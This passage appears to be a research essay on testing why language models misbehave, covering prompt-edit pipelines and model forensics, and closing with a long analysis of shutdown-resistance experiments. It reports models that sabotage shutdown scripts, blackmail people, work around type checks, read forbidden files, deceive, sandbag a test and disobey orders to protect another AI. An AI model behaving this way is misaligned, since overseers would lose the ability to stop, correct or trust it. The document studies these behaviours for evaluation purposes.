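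Suppose the behaviour disappears in the imaginary 0.9 and 0.1 test, as one explanation predicted. If that explanation were false and its rival true, the behaviour would have persisted 90 per cent of the time, so the explanation has passed with a severity of 0.9. In the 0.6 and 0.5 test, the behaviour would have persisted only half the time, so the severity is 0.5.

Severity also depends on how the investigator found the result. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of all responses and no edit affects it. By chance, about 5 per cent of edits will still produce a batch of 30 responses in which it occurs ten times or fewer. An investigator who tries 15 edits has a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one such batch, and might then announce that the edited feature was the cause. A likelihood ratio calculated for that edit alone does not account for the other 14. Drawing 30 fresh responses to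 the same edit would expose most of these flukes. The `randomNum` result does not need this check, because an investigator could try millions of useless edits without expecting a fall from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30.

Researchers in other fields often guard against such flukes by publishing their predictions and methods in advance (preregistration). Rubin (2025) argues that this does not make a test's severity easier to judge if researchers may later depart from their plan, because each departure raises the error rate by an unknown amount. Investigators of language models usually choose each edit after seeing the result of the last, so a fresh batch of responses is probably a better safeguard than preregistration.

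The phrase "had it been false" is harder to apply. The claim that range-like names cause Gemma's error could be false because the real cause is the arithmetic, the exact words `max` and `min`, or something nobody has thought of. The renaming to `a` and `b` was a severe test against the arithmetic but not against the exact words. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that calculating the probability of a result if the claim is false requires first deciding how likely each rival is, and Mayo hoped to do without such prior probabilities. Her definition also covers a claim that is "specifically flawed", so an investigator can name one way an explanation might be wrong and ask whether the test would have caught it. The answer applies only to the flaws they have named.

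David Watson has used Mayo's standard to criticise popular tools for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, score each input feature by how much it contributed to a particular prediction. Watson argues that such a score is a causal claim, because it implies that changing the feature would change the prediction. The claim should therefore have to pass tests that it would probably fail if it were wrong. Yet the most popular tools do not report how often they credit a feature that made no difference or miss one that did.

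Watson gives two reasons why this matters. LIME and SHAP fit a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. If the behaviour is strongly curved there, the same feature can get a positive, negative or zero score, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the tool uses. The tools also work poorly when features are correlated, as race and postcode often are. Watson cites researchers who built a deliberately racist classifier and disguised it so that both LIME and SHAP made it look fair. He mentions some exceptions, including a method that looks for conditions under which a prediction stays the same and guarantees a minimum level of accuracy for them. He wrote mostly about models that sort people or cases into categories. His criticism applies less to an investigator who edits a prompt and measures the result, because that investigator has at least run a test that could have shown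 the explanation was wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to supply the missing error rates for tools that look inside a neural network. The researcher applies the tool to the real network, scores how well the resulting explanation fits, and does the same with many randomised copies, made for example by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. To get the *p*-value, the researcher counts the random copies that score at least as well as the real network, adds one, and divides by the total number of copies plus one. If none of 99 copies does as well, the *p*-value is 0.01. If the tool finds equally convincing explanations in random networks, its explanation of the real one is not evidence about that network. A low *p*-value means the tool would be unlikely to find an equally good fit in a random network, but it does not show that the explanation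 is better than a rival that would also beat the random copies.

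## Testing explanations by editing the prompt or the environment

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the feature it names, sample the model again and compare the behaviour rates. The feature may be in the prompt, like the parameter names in the `randomNum` case, or in the environment, meaning the files, tools and messages the model encounters during a task. The investigator needs no access to the model's internals, and anyone else who can sample the model can check the result. However, it is difficult to change one feature without changing others.

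### An automated pipeline

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that has run such tests on thousands of behaviours, including the `randomNum` error. AI systems do nearly all the work, in four stages.

For each evaluation run, Karvonen and colleagues first drew 30 responses from the model under study to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. WildChat contains many near-identical requests from automated programs, so they kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters.

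Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each prompt with its 30 responses and scores how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and meets the 30 per cent minimum rate. Opus also writes the fixed yes/no question used to measure it. This screening took more manual effort than any other part of the pipeline. When Opus had only written criteria, it picked dull and repetitive behaviours, so Karvonen and colleagues reviewed its choices many times and added examples of what they wanted.

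In the third stage, an investigator agent, again Opus 4.6, runs 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour in the evaluation runs. It edits the prompt, receives 30 new responses and sees how much the behaviour's rate has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades each response, so the investigator does not grade its own experiments. In one investigation, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

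Finally, a judge reads the whole record and rates how well the experiments support the explanation, from 1 to 10. It checks whether the yes/no question captures the behaviour, whether each edit did what its description claims, and whether the experiments isolate the cause. Karvonen and colleagues averaged five such ratings and kept only investigations with an average of at least 8. The judge worked separately from the investigator, but both were Opus 4.6, so the judge may accept the same mistaken explanations. Karvonen and colleagues expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

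### How large a change counts

Experimenters also need a rule for deciding which measured changes count as effects. Karvonen and colleagues count a change of at least 50 percentage points as an effect and a change of at most 15 points as no effect, and they discard changes in between. Renaming Gemma's parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, which counts as an effect under this rule.

The wide gap between the two thresholds protects against sampling noise. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of all responses and an edit has no effect on it. Two batches of 30 responses will still differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time. Almost all of these differences fall in the discarded range, because chance alone will produce a 50-point difference well under once in a thousand tries.

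Chance can hide a real effect. If an edit truly lowers the rate from 80 to 50 per cent, two batches of 30 will still differ by 15 points or less about one time in ten, and the pipeline will record no effect. Investigators refute a rival explanation by showing that the edit based on it does nothing, so a rival refuted this way could still be responsible for a small part of the behaviour.

A large change can also mislead, if the edit altered several things at once or if the behaviour is unstable. Minor changes to a prompt can change the name of a story's main character from "Sarah" to "Anna" for no apparent reason, and an investigator could easily mistake that for a discovery. CHIVE has three filters against such results:

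- An AI judge removes vague explanations, such as a claim that some combination of story elements makes a model choose a particular name.
- Another agent repeats each experiment from a description of the edit's purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician". If the result depended on the exact wording of the first edit, the new version will probably not reproduce it.
- A model that does not know the result compares the original and edited prompts and flags any edit that changed more than one factor.

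For Gemma, 1,637 claims about the effects of edits reached the last two filters. Repeat experiments confirmed 1,433, and 1,294 of those also passed the check for extra changes. About a fifth therefore failed, even though the judge had scored the investigations they came from 8 or higher. Changing only one factor is evidently difficult, even for an investigator that has been told to do so and can see the whole prompt.

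Each investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus usage, made up of 96 cents for the experiments, 75 cents for the judge and 20 cents for screening. This excludes the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B could also produce successful investigations at less than a tenth of the price. A weaker investigator may propose fewer hypotheses, but it cannot change the measured result of an edit.

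They also used these results as ground truth for testing other methods, and found that tools for reading activations did not help an AI agent predict what an edit would do.

### Reading the reasoning and testing its predictions

Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are ordinary, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. When a model appears to have broken a rule deliberately, the main question is whether it knew what it was doing, and finding the words that triggered the behaviour does not answer that. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the investigator traced this to a system-prompt line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A company could use this finding to remove the line, but it would still not know whether the model understood that it was helping someone do wrong.

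Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a worrying action. *Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-step protocol for it. Investigators read the model's chain of thought to collect hypotheses, then test each hypothesis's predictions, mainly by changing the environment. The researchers practised on six simulated tasks in which models behaved in worrying ways. Nobody knew the models' true motives, so the researchers looked for independent experiments that supported the same answer.

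*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the simplest of the experiments. One of the tasks was the software job in which Kimi K2 Thinking broke its instructions in 13 per cent of runs. Kimi had to set up an automatic check that would run whenever someone saved a change to the project, add a small marker file and save its work. The check looked for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data), and the project already contained a great many. Kimi's change was blocked until it fixed every error or found a way round the check. Kimi remarked on how much work the fixes would be, and sometimes justified the workaround by claiming that its approach was "more proper" than the user's.

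If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. This supports laziness, but some rival explanations predict the same result. Kimi may have treated repairing hundreds of unrelated errors as beyond the scope of a small request. It may also have been unable to fix so many, although in other runs it fixed them all.

The investigators then considered whether Kimi had misunderstood and believed that it should leave the errors alone. If so, Kimi should sometimes give that answer when asked about the situation in the third person, instead of as its own task. It never did, so they concluded that the workaround was intentional.

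A third-person answer may not show what a model believed while it was working, though. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, also examines models that took forbidden or doubtful shortcuts. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. According to a reader's comment on the post, when the investigators asked whether this had been legitimate, Kimi said yes 80 per cent of the time if the question continued its own run, and never if the question was in the third person. Kimi may have known that reading the file was wrong and made excuses for itself. Or the details of the task may have persuaded it that the file was fair to use, an impression it lost when it considered the case from outside. If the second explanation is right, a model could be confused during a task and still say, when asked in the third person, that the action was wrong.

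The investigators also tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of its workaround for the type errors. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow option would miss the workaround, and a broad option would reveal it. Kimi chose the narrow option no more often after using the workaround than after fixing every error.

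This result is weak evidence that Kimi meant no harm. Kimi may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. A model can also knowingly break an instruction without trying to hide it, and knowingly violating the user's intent meets the post's definition of misalignment. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong.

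In general, they treat a successful prediction as strong support for a hypothesis if the prediction was specific, but advise changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because a badly designed experiment is often the more likely cause. This makes it difficult to eliminate explanations, since an investigator can only do so through a failed prediction. An investigator can address this with a positive control, a separate run in which the behaviour is known to be present, to show that the test would detect it. In the Kimi case, the control could be a model instructed to hide its workaround. If that model chose the narrow review and Kimi still did not, Kimi's choice would be much stronger evidence that it was not trying to hide its workaround.

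The case would also have fallen below CHIVE's 30 per cent minimum. An investigator would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 13 per cent from one of 5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each run is a whole coding session, which takes far longer than a single reply to a prompt.

### When several causes act together

Changing one feature at a time works best when the behaviour has one main cause, but Singh and Kroiz found a case with several. They asked Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. A legal review among the company's documents revealed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance. In 65 per cent of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email, which Singh and Kroiz classed as whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material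 with something mundane, the rate fell to zero.

So the surveillance material was necessary, but it could have mattered for several reasons. Singh and Kroiz used Kimi's reasoning to list the candidates, which were concerns about ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation, and the possibility that Kimi thought it had been instructed to speak up. They then removed the material relevant to each one. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, but this only lowered the rate to 35 per cent. Most of the other edits lowered it by about 10 points, and removing the material about protecting the company made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several of these factors at once.

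Single edits can understate a cause. Suppose there are three reasons for the warning, each of which would on its own lead Kimi to add it in 60 per cent of runs, independently of the others. With all three present, Kimi omits the warning only if none of them works, which has a probability of 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, so it adds the warning in 94 per cent of runs. Removing any one reason lowers this rate only to 84 per cent, a change of 10 points, which CHIVE would record as no effect. An investigator who tested the reasons separately would reject all three, though together they fully explain the warning.

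Singh and Kroiz found something similar with the company's location. Moving it from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but lowered the rate noticeably once they had removed several other motives. They also found that Kimi's explanations of its actions were a poor guide to the size of each effect. Kimi cited many motives, and the ethical ones were not the most frequent.

Their next edit changed the email's recipient but kept its content the same. Kimi added the warning in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent when writing to a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. A model concerned mainly with public accountability should have warned the reporter and the regulator most often. Singh and Kroiz infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company was part of the cause. However, the edit doesn't isolate the effect of financial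 stake, because changing the recipient also changes what people would normally put in such an email. For example, a legal problem would often come up in a message to a board but rarely in one to a landlord.

They also checked whether Kimi was behaving well because it suspected a test. It mentioned this suspicion in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and it behaved almost identically in the rest. They suggest that Kimi may have noticed that the situation was artificial without working out what the researchers were measuring, in which case it would have had no obvious way to adjust its behaviour. The comparison can only detect suspicions that Kimi wrote down.

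*Propensity Inference* (2026) applies the same idea across many models, measuring how much each feature of an environment affects unsanctioned behaviour. One feature was whether the action would achieve anything. This should strongly affect the behaviour of a model pursuing a goal, since a forbidden action that won't work doesn't help it reach that goal. The effect was small, which the researchers take as some evidence that the models were reacting more to dramatic features of the scenario than to the consequences of their actions.

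The researchers raise two problems with that reading. They could not tell whether the models had understood how effective the action would be. They had also described threats and conflicts between goals at length, often over several paragraphs, while their hints about effectiveness tended to be subtler, so the edits being compared differed in prominence as well as content. The post on misalignment warning shots calls a similar fault an incomplete intervention, where the investigator means to remove a factor but leaves some of it in place.

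### Testing one sentence of the reasoning

The investigator can edit the model's own reasoning as well as the prompt. In the best-known experiments on blackmail, models that learned of a plan to delete them sometimes blackmailed a person involved. The post on warning shots presents two results against the obvious explanation, self-preservation. One comes from editing the prompt and the other from editing the reasoning.

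Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction from the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1 then blackmailed people in 18 per cent of runs, down from 86 per cent, so an instruction that looked like background was responsible for most of the blackmail. Self-preservation may still have played a part, because the instruction may have worked by prompting the model to think about its own survival. A simpler explanation, that the model took the instruction as a cue to act dramatically, also predicts the fall.

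Resampling the reasoning helps to separate rival explanations. The investigator picks a sentence in a chain of thought, such as one expressing worry about being deleted, cuts the text off just before it, and has the model continue from there many times. If the sentence helps to cause the blackmail, continuations without a similar sentence should end in blackmail less often than those with one. The investigator has to sort the continuations by meaning, because the same idea may appear in different words a few lines later.

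Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This is evidence against the simplest self-preservation explanation, in which the model reasons from a wish to survive to a threat. It is weaker evidence against a motive that the model never writes down. The model might already be disposed to blackmail when it mentions survival, making the sentence a by-product of that disposition. The result may also not hold for other models.

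In another case, resampling showed that a suspected cause explained only part of the behaviour. DeepSeek R1 sometimes gave deceptive answers, and Singh and Kroiz traced this to a wish to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented for it. R1 reasoned that it was the same model as before and so had the same ethics. According to the reader's comment, removing sentences of this kind lowered the rate of deception from 46.9 to 33 per cent. About two-thirds of the deception remained, so the sentences were one cause among several.

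The blackmail figures describe an older model. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on its original blackmail tests, including in later Claude system cards. It still finds worrying behaviour when it writes new simulated workplaces and runs models through them, so a low rate on the original test does not establish that the underlying tendency has gone. Newer models are also harder to study with a single clean edit. Karvonen and colleagues found that more capable models showed fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues report that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones. A strategic model should respond to changes in what it would gain by cheating, which an investigator can test directly.

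After a model carries out a real cyber-attack, an investigator may want to know whether it thought the events were simulated. They could edit the transcript to make it clearer that the events were real, then run the model again. If the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real, it should attack less often after the edit. Continued attacks would count against that explanation, but only if the edit convinced the model. It might still suspect a simulation, since people who build tests also say their scenarios are real.

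### What the investigator needs in order to replay an incident

All these methods require putting the model back into the situation. This is easy when researchers built the situation themselves. After an incident in actual use, it is possible only if someone kept the material. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the minimum is the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Companies also need to monitor their models' work for such incidents, with few false alarms because each investigation takes a lot of labour.

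Even a complete record may not be enough if the model was using live services, such as a website or another company's computer system. Those services will have changed since, and repeating an attack on them would mean attacking them again. The post suggests having a language model generate the services' replies. The replies would have to be convincing, because the model under investigation might behave differently if it noticed they were invented.

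Outside investigators also need permission. The transcripts of AISI's July 2026 cyber-security tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, contained sensitive information. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agreement that let a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. All the paper's results are based on the full transcripts. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent AI evaluator, for its own review.

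Randomness limits what we can learn about a single action, however good the records are. The survey *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats the unpredictability of a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Replaying a transcript shows how often the model takes the action in that situation, but it can't show what decided the outcome on the original run.

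If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again, and many more to compare the rate with and without an edit. Starting replays partway through the transcript can reduce the number needed. If the action is common when the model continues from the fortieth message and rare when it continues from the twentieth, something in between made it more likely, and repeatedly halving the interval will narrow down where. Edits near that point can then test why the model acted once it had reached it. Explaining how the model got there requires going back to earlier messages, where the action is rare again and each comparison needs thousands of runs.

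## A worked dispute over why some models resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that some language models had disabled a script that was about to shut down the computer they were running on. Other researchers proposed explanations and tested them on the same task. By 2026 the main parties agreed on much of the answer, but the experiments had ruled out less than they first seemed to.

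### The experiment and the first results

Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems and access to a command line for fetching them one at a time. After the third problem, a notice warned that the next request would shut the machine down. The model could make the request anyway and leave the remaining problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script first. In the initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, while Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 3 never did.

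The models had not been told anything about shutdown in those runs, so Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Codex-mini still sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied.

Commenters pointed out that the models' instructions now conflicted, because a model can't finish its problems after it has been shut down. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts. The plainest told the model to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Another made shutdown a formal exception to the task, and a third put the shutdown instruction in capitals. The strongest also added that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording generally reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's models often still disabled the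 script.

It looks odd that Codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 47 per cent of runs with the plainest of the four prompts, far more than with the shorter and vaguer instruction. Palisade had changed several details of the set-up between the two experiments, and moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect.

Moving the instruction to the system prompt also tested one of the models' explanations for ignoring it. When the instruction was in the user's message, they often justified disobeying it on the grounds that the developer's instructions, which go in the system prompt, outrank the user's. OpenAI does train its models to rank instructions this way. If that had been the real reason, the models should have obeyed more often after the move, but they obeyed less often. Palisade concluded that the explanation was probably a rationalisation.

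### What the explanations predict

There were three main explanations. The models might have had a drive to survive. Theorists have long expected this of capable AI systems because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Or the models might have had a drive to finish the task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle, perhaps because developers reward them in training for finishing tasks. Or they might have been unsure which of the two instructions took priority.

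Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own version of Palisade's environment. The table gives the predictions for five versions of the task, assuming that either drive, if it exists, is strong enough to override instructions. "High" means the model should usually avoid the shutdown, and "some" means it should do so less often.

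| Explanation | No instruction about shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown takes priority | Same, and told it will be wiped and replaced | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to survive | High | High | High | High | High |
| Drive to finish the task | High | High | High | High | None |
| Uncertainty about which instruction comes first | High | Some | None | None | None |
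| *Observed in Gemini 2.5 Pro* | *93%* | *16%* | *0%* | *0%* | *0%* |

Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs. Gemini's results match the uncertainty row throughout. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version with the clarified instructions, and in all 500 when the shutdown came after the task. If a model showed no resistance in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3 per cent. For 500 runs, the rate is probably below 0.6 per cent.

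Gemini's reasoning supported the same conclusion. Whenever it was told to allow shutdown and didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task, or at least to avoid losing its progress.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model only looked at the script first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its figures are not comparable with the 16 per cent. By Palisade's measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied in every run once it was told to allow shutdown.

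The clarified prompt ranked the instructions, but it also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes made no request, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the fall from 16 per cent to zero may therefore be due to the clearer procedure rather than the ranking.

An independent replication suggests that this was only part of the explanation. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini and kept Palisade's narrower measure. With Palisade's prompt, the sabotage rate was about 15 per cent in 100 runs. Palisade had found 23.4 per cent in 1,000 runs, a difference that chance could explain. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, there was no sabotage in 100 runs, which rules out a rate much above 3 per cent, but only for o4-mini.

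### The weak drive that survived the test

The DeepMind result is strong evidence that, in those three models at least, neither a survival drive nor a drive to finish the task overrides clear orders. Critics replied that a weaker drive could explain the resistance. A model might recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its goal and give that some weight, but give more weight to explicit instructions. One critic thought this a better explanation than ambiguity, and argued that forbidding one bad behaviour in a prompt shows little about the reasoning that led to it.

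A weak survival drive of this kind would produce the same row in the table as uncertainty. The model would resist when nobody had told it what to do about shutdown, resist less when told to allow it, and comply when told that shutdown came first. A weak drive to finish the task would produce the same results. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore about 1 for the whole experiment.

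Rajamanoharan and Nanda threatened to wipe and replace the model to bring out any survival instinct, but this could not rule out a weak one. They added the threat only to the prompt that already gave shutdown priority, which a model with a weak survival drive would obey despite the threat. Their control with the shutdown after the task has a similar flaw. The model had no task left to protect, but the shutdown arrived as an instruction, which such a model would also obey.

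Nanda accepted much of this. He said instruction-following and what he called narrow instrumental convergence were enough to explain the results, but that the results did not rule out a general survival drive. Narrow instrumental convergence meant that a model told to do a task may resist whatever would stop that task, whereas a general drive would make it preserve itself whatever it had been told to do. He no longer counted Palisade's experiment as evidence for a general drive, but still thought it plausible that one had a subtle effect.

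His critic did not think the distinction mattered much. He argued that a model that works out anew in every conversation that staying on would help with its current goal will resist shutdown as reliably as a model with a lasting wish to survive. Nanda replied that people can control a goal given in the prompt by adding that obeying a shutdown always comes first, and the experiments suggest that current models mostly follow this instruction. But such an instruction might not override a goal the model carries from one conversation to the next. So part of the disagreement was about which kind of behaviour is dangerous, which more runs of the maths task could not settle.

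Another critic doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous, arguing that someone told to hand over their pen during a quiz if asked would not try to hide it. The DeepMind side compared the task to an escape room. The problems were trivially easy and the shutdown notice was sudden and dramatic, so a model might well take the notice for the real puzzle. A language model that graded Gemini's reasoning found signs of this mistake in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs when the prompt had no instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent of the far fewer non-compliant runs when Gemini had been told to allow shutdown. This explanation differs from uncertainty about priority, although the same sentence in the prompt could address both.

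Palisade's data include evidence against simple confusion as the explanation. In one run, a model repeated its instruction not to interfere with the shutdown mechanism "in any way", then reported that it had disabled the mechanism to collect the remaining problems. The model may still have thought the task mattered more, but it is very unlikely to have missed the instruction.

A Palisade researcher later wrote that he and Nanda had talked and both thought the resistance came substantially from "something like a task-completion drive" and not from a general wish to survive. He added that Palisade had never claimed otherwise. By his account, DeepMind had refuted an explanation that Palisade did not hold, though Palisade had tested for a survival motive and left the question open in its 2025 report.

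The agreement also obscures a difference between two explanations. In their 2026 post *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised on, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh still attribute the resistance to unclear priorities, and describe a learned tendency to finish tasks as one of the alternatives. Both explanations could hold if models tend to finish the task whenever instructions are ambiguous, but they suggest different remedies. Better prompts should fix the resistance if ambiguity is the only cause, while a trained tendency will presumably persist in situations the prompts didn't anticipate.

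### Raising the stakes without giving an order

Palisade ran one comparison that does separate a survival drive from a drive to finish the task. It kept the instruction to allow shutdown and added a warning that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that the model would never run again. If a model resists only to finish the problems, the warning should make no difference, because the same problems go unfinished either way. If it has even a weak survival drive, it should resist more. Every model Palisade tested resisted substantially more with the warning.

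This is the best evidence for a survival motive, but it is not strong. Palisade thought the warning was so unrealistic that the models probably recognised it as fiction, so they may have been playing the role of an AI that fights for its life. If the models were resisting in order to survive, replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" should also have reduced their resistance, but it did so only in o3.

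One independent experimenter got a different result after rewriting the prompt as a scoring rule. The model earned points for the user's task until it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. Adding a very similar line about never running again did not make the models resist noticeably more. He took this as evidence that the models were acting as if an unseen grader would mark them at the end of the session, and argued that a survival instinct that gives way whenever the current task requires it is not really a survival instinct. That argument depends partly on what counts as an instinct. He had also refined his wording on two of the models he then tested, which makes the results for those two less convincing.

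Kroiz and Singh made a cleaner comparison in a related case, the maths test in which DeepSeek R1 read that a high score would prevent its deployment. R1 underperformed in about 60 per cent of runs and o3 in 31.6 per cent. The researchers then removed wording that seemed to ask for a low score and moved the consequences into a part of the file marked as not meant for models, with a note that the policy still applied. The rates fell to 4.2 per cent for R1, close to its ordinary error rate, and to zero for o3. The file still gave the reason to underperform, and the researchers added no order to accept the consequences, so the result helps test for a weak drive in a way that the shutdown experiment does not. However, the edit may have weakened the threat as well as the ambiguity, since a model could reasonably ignore a section marked as not for models.

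### Thirteen models, then seven newer ones

Palisade's full paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), appeared in a machine-learning journal and covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models again obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. Some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

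*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most resistant models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when given no instruction about it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, its rate fell to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the model was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

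Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported instead that stricter wording had raised Grok 4's rate from 93 to 97 per cent. The placement of the instruction may explain the discrepancy, because it mattered so much for the other models. If it does, Grok 4 is poor evidence for the ambiguity explanation, because moving an instruction from one message to another does not change its meaning. DeepMind did not report testing its clarified prompt on Grok 4, the model whose behaviour most needed explaining, so its result for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini does not extend to that model.

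Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of using such results to argue for catastrophic risk, points out that the stubborn resistance was largely confined to this one model. He reads most of the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair as a claim about whether models defy clear orders, but less fair as a claim about what they do without clear orders, since o3 and GPT-5 then resisted about nine times in ten.

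The most recent evidence comes from newer models doing more ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming and command-line tasks, then observed how the model under test responded. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8 per cent of responses did not comply on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' work. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on the command-line tasks, 11.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of the three.

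Those rates depended heavily on the signature check. In an earlier round without it, Qwen failed to comply in 47.5 per cent of responses on the command-line tasks, and Fable 5 in 23 per cent, compared with zero once the check was added. This suggests that a model may fail to comply because it doubts the request is genuine, an explanation missing from the 2025 list. The same two models also rarely stopped when the researchers hid a forged shutdown request in files the models read. Fable 5 obeyed 1 of 32 forgeries and Qwen none, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Doubt is a less likely explanation of Palisade's results, because a model that thought the notice was fake would have had no need to disable the script.

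Some resistance remained after the doubt was removed. In the developers' recordings, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that it was valid. In one run, Moonshot's Kimi K3 confirmed the signature, then asked for a delay because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

Some of the differences between the stop requests also suggest that the task mattered more than survival. On the developers' recordings, the request with the highest non-compliance, 2.7 per cent, was a polite "stop now" that threatened only the task. A message saying that the task had been cancelled had the lowest rate in all three settings. But a model with a survival drive might also show little resistance to a cancellation, since that message, unlike most of the others, did not tell it to terminate. Biyani and colleagues note that they tested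 only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. They also did not test whether a model would try to prevent anyone from making the request.

Other experiments found behaviour that a drive to finish the task does not predict. In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, most models still blackmailed someone when they had no assigned goal and the replacement model shared the company's aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews these scenarios and concludes that such evidence cannot yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by how researchers build the scenario. Fortune (2026) reported a working paper from two University of California campuses in which seven models disobeyed their instructions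 in order to prevent a different AI model from being shut down. A wish to finish the task or to survive does not explain this very well, though a model playing a part from science fiction might behave this way.

### A test on which the remaining explanations differ

Researchers could compare the remaining explanations by changing what the shutdown threatens. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) have a model decide whether to go ahead with a software upgrade that would replace one AI model with another, and look for logical inconsistencies in its decisions. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the model plays the deployed system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. Migliarini and colleagues infer self-preservation if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the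 same costs when it is the replacement. A drive to finish a task would not produce this difference. However, a model that argues for whichever side it is given would produce the same inconsistency, and what it recommends on paper may differ from what it does when it encounters a shutdown script.

A version of Palisade's task could test actions instead. The prompt should not say whether to allow shutdown, because all the remaining explanations predict that a model will obey a clear order. The researchers would then vary the notice and its timing.

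| Version | Weak drive to survive | Weak drive to finish the task | Uncertainty about priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine shuts down, but another model will finish the problems | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| The machine keeps running, but the remaining problems are withdrawn | Complies | Resists | Resists |
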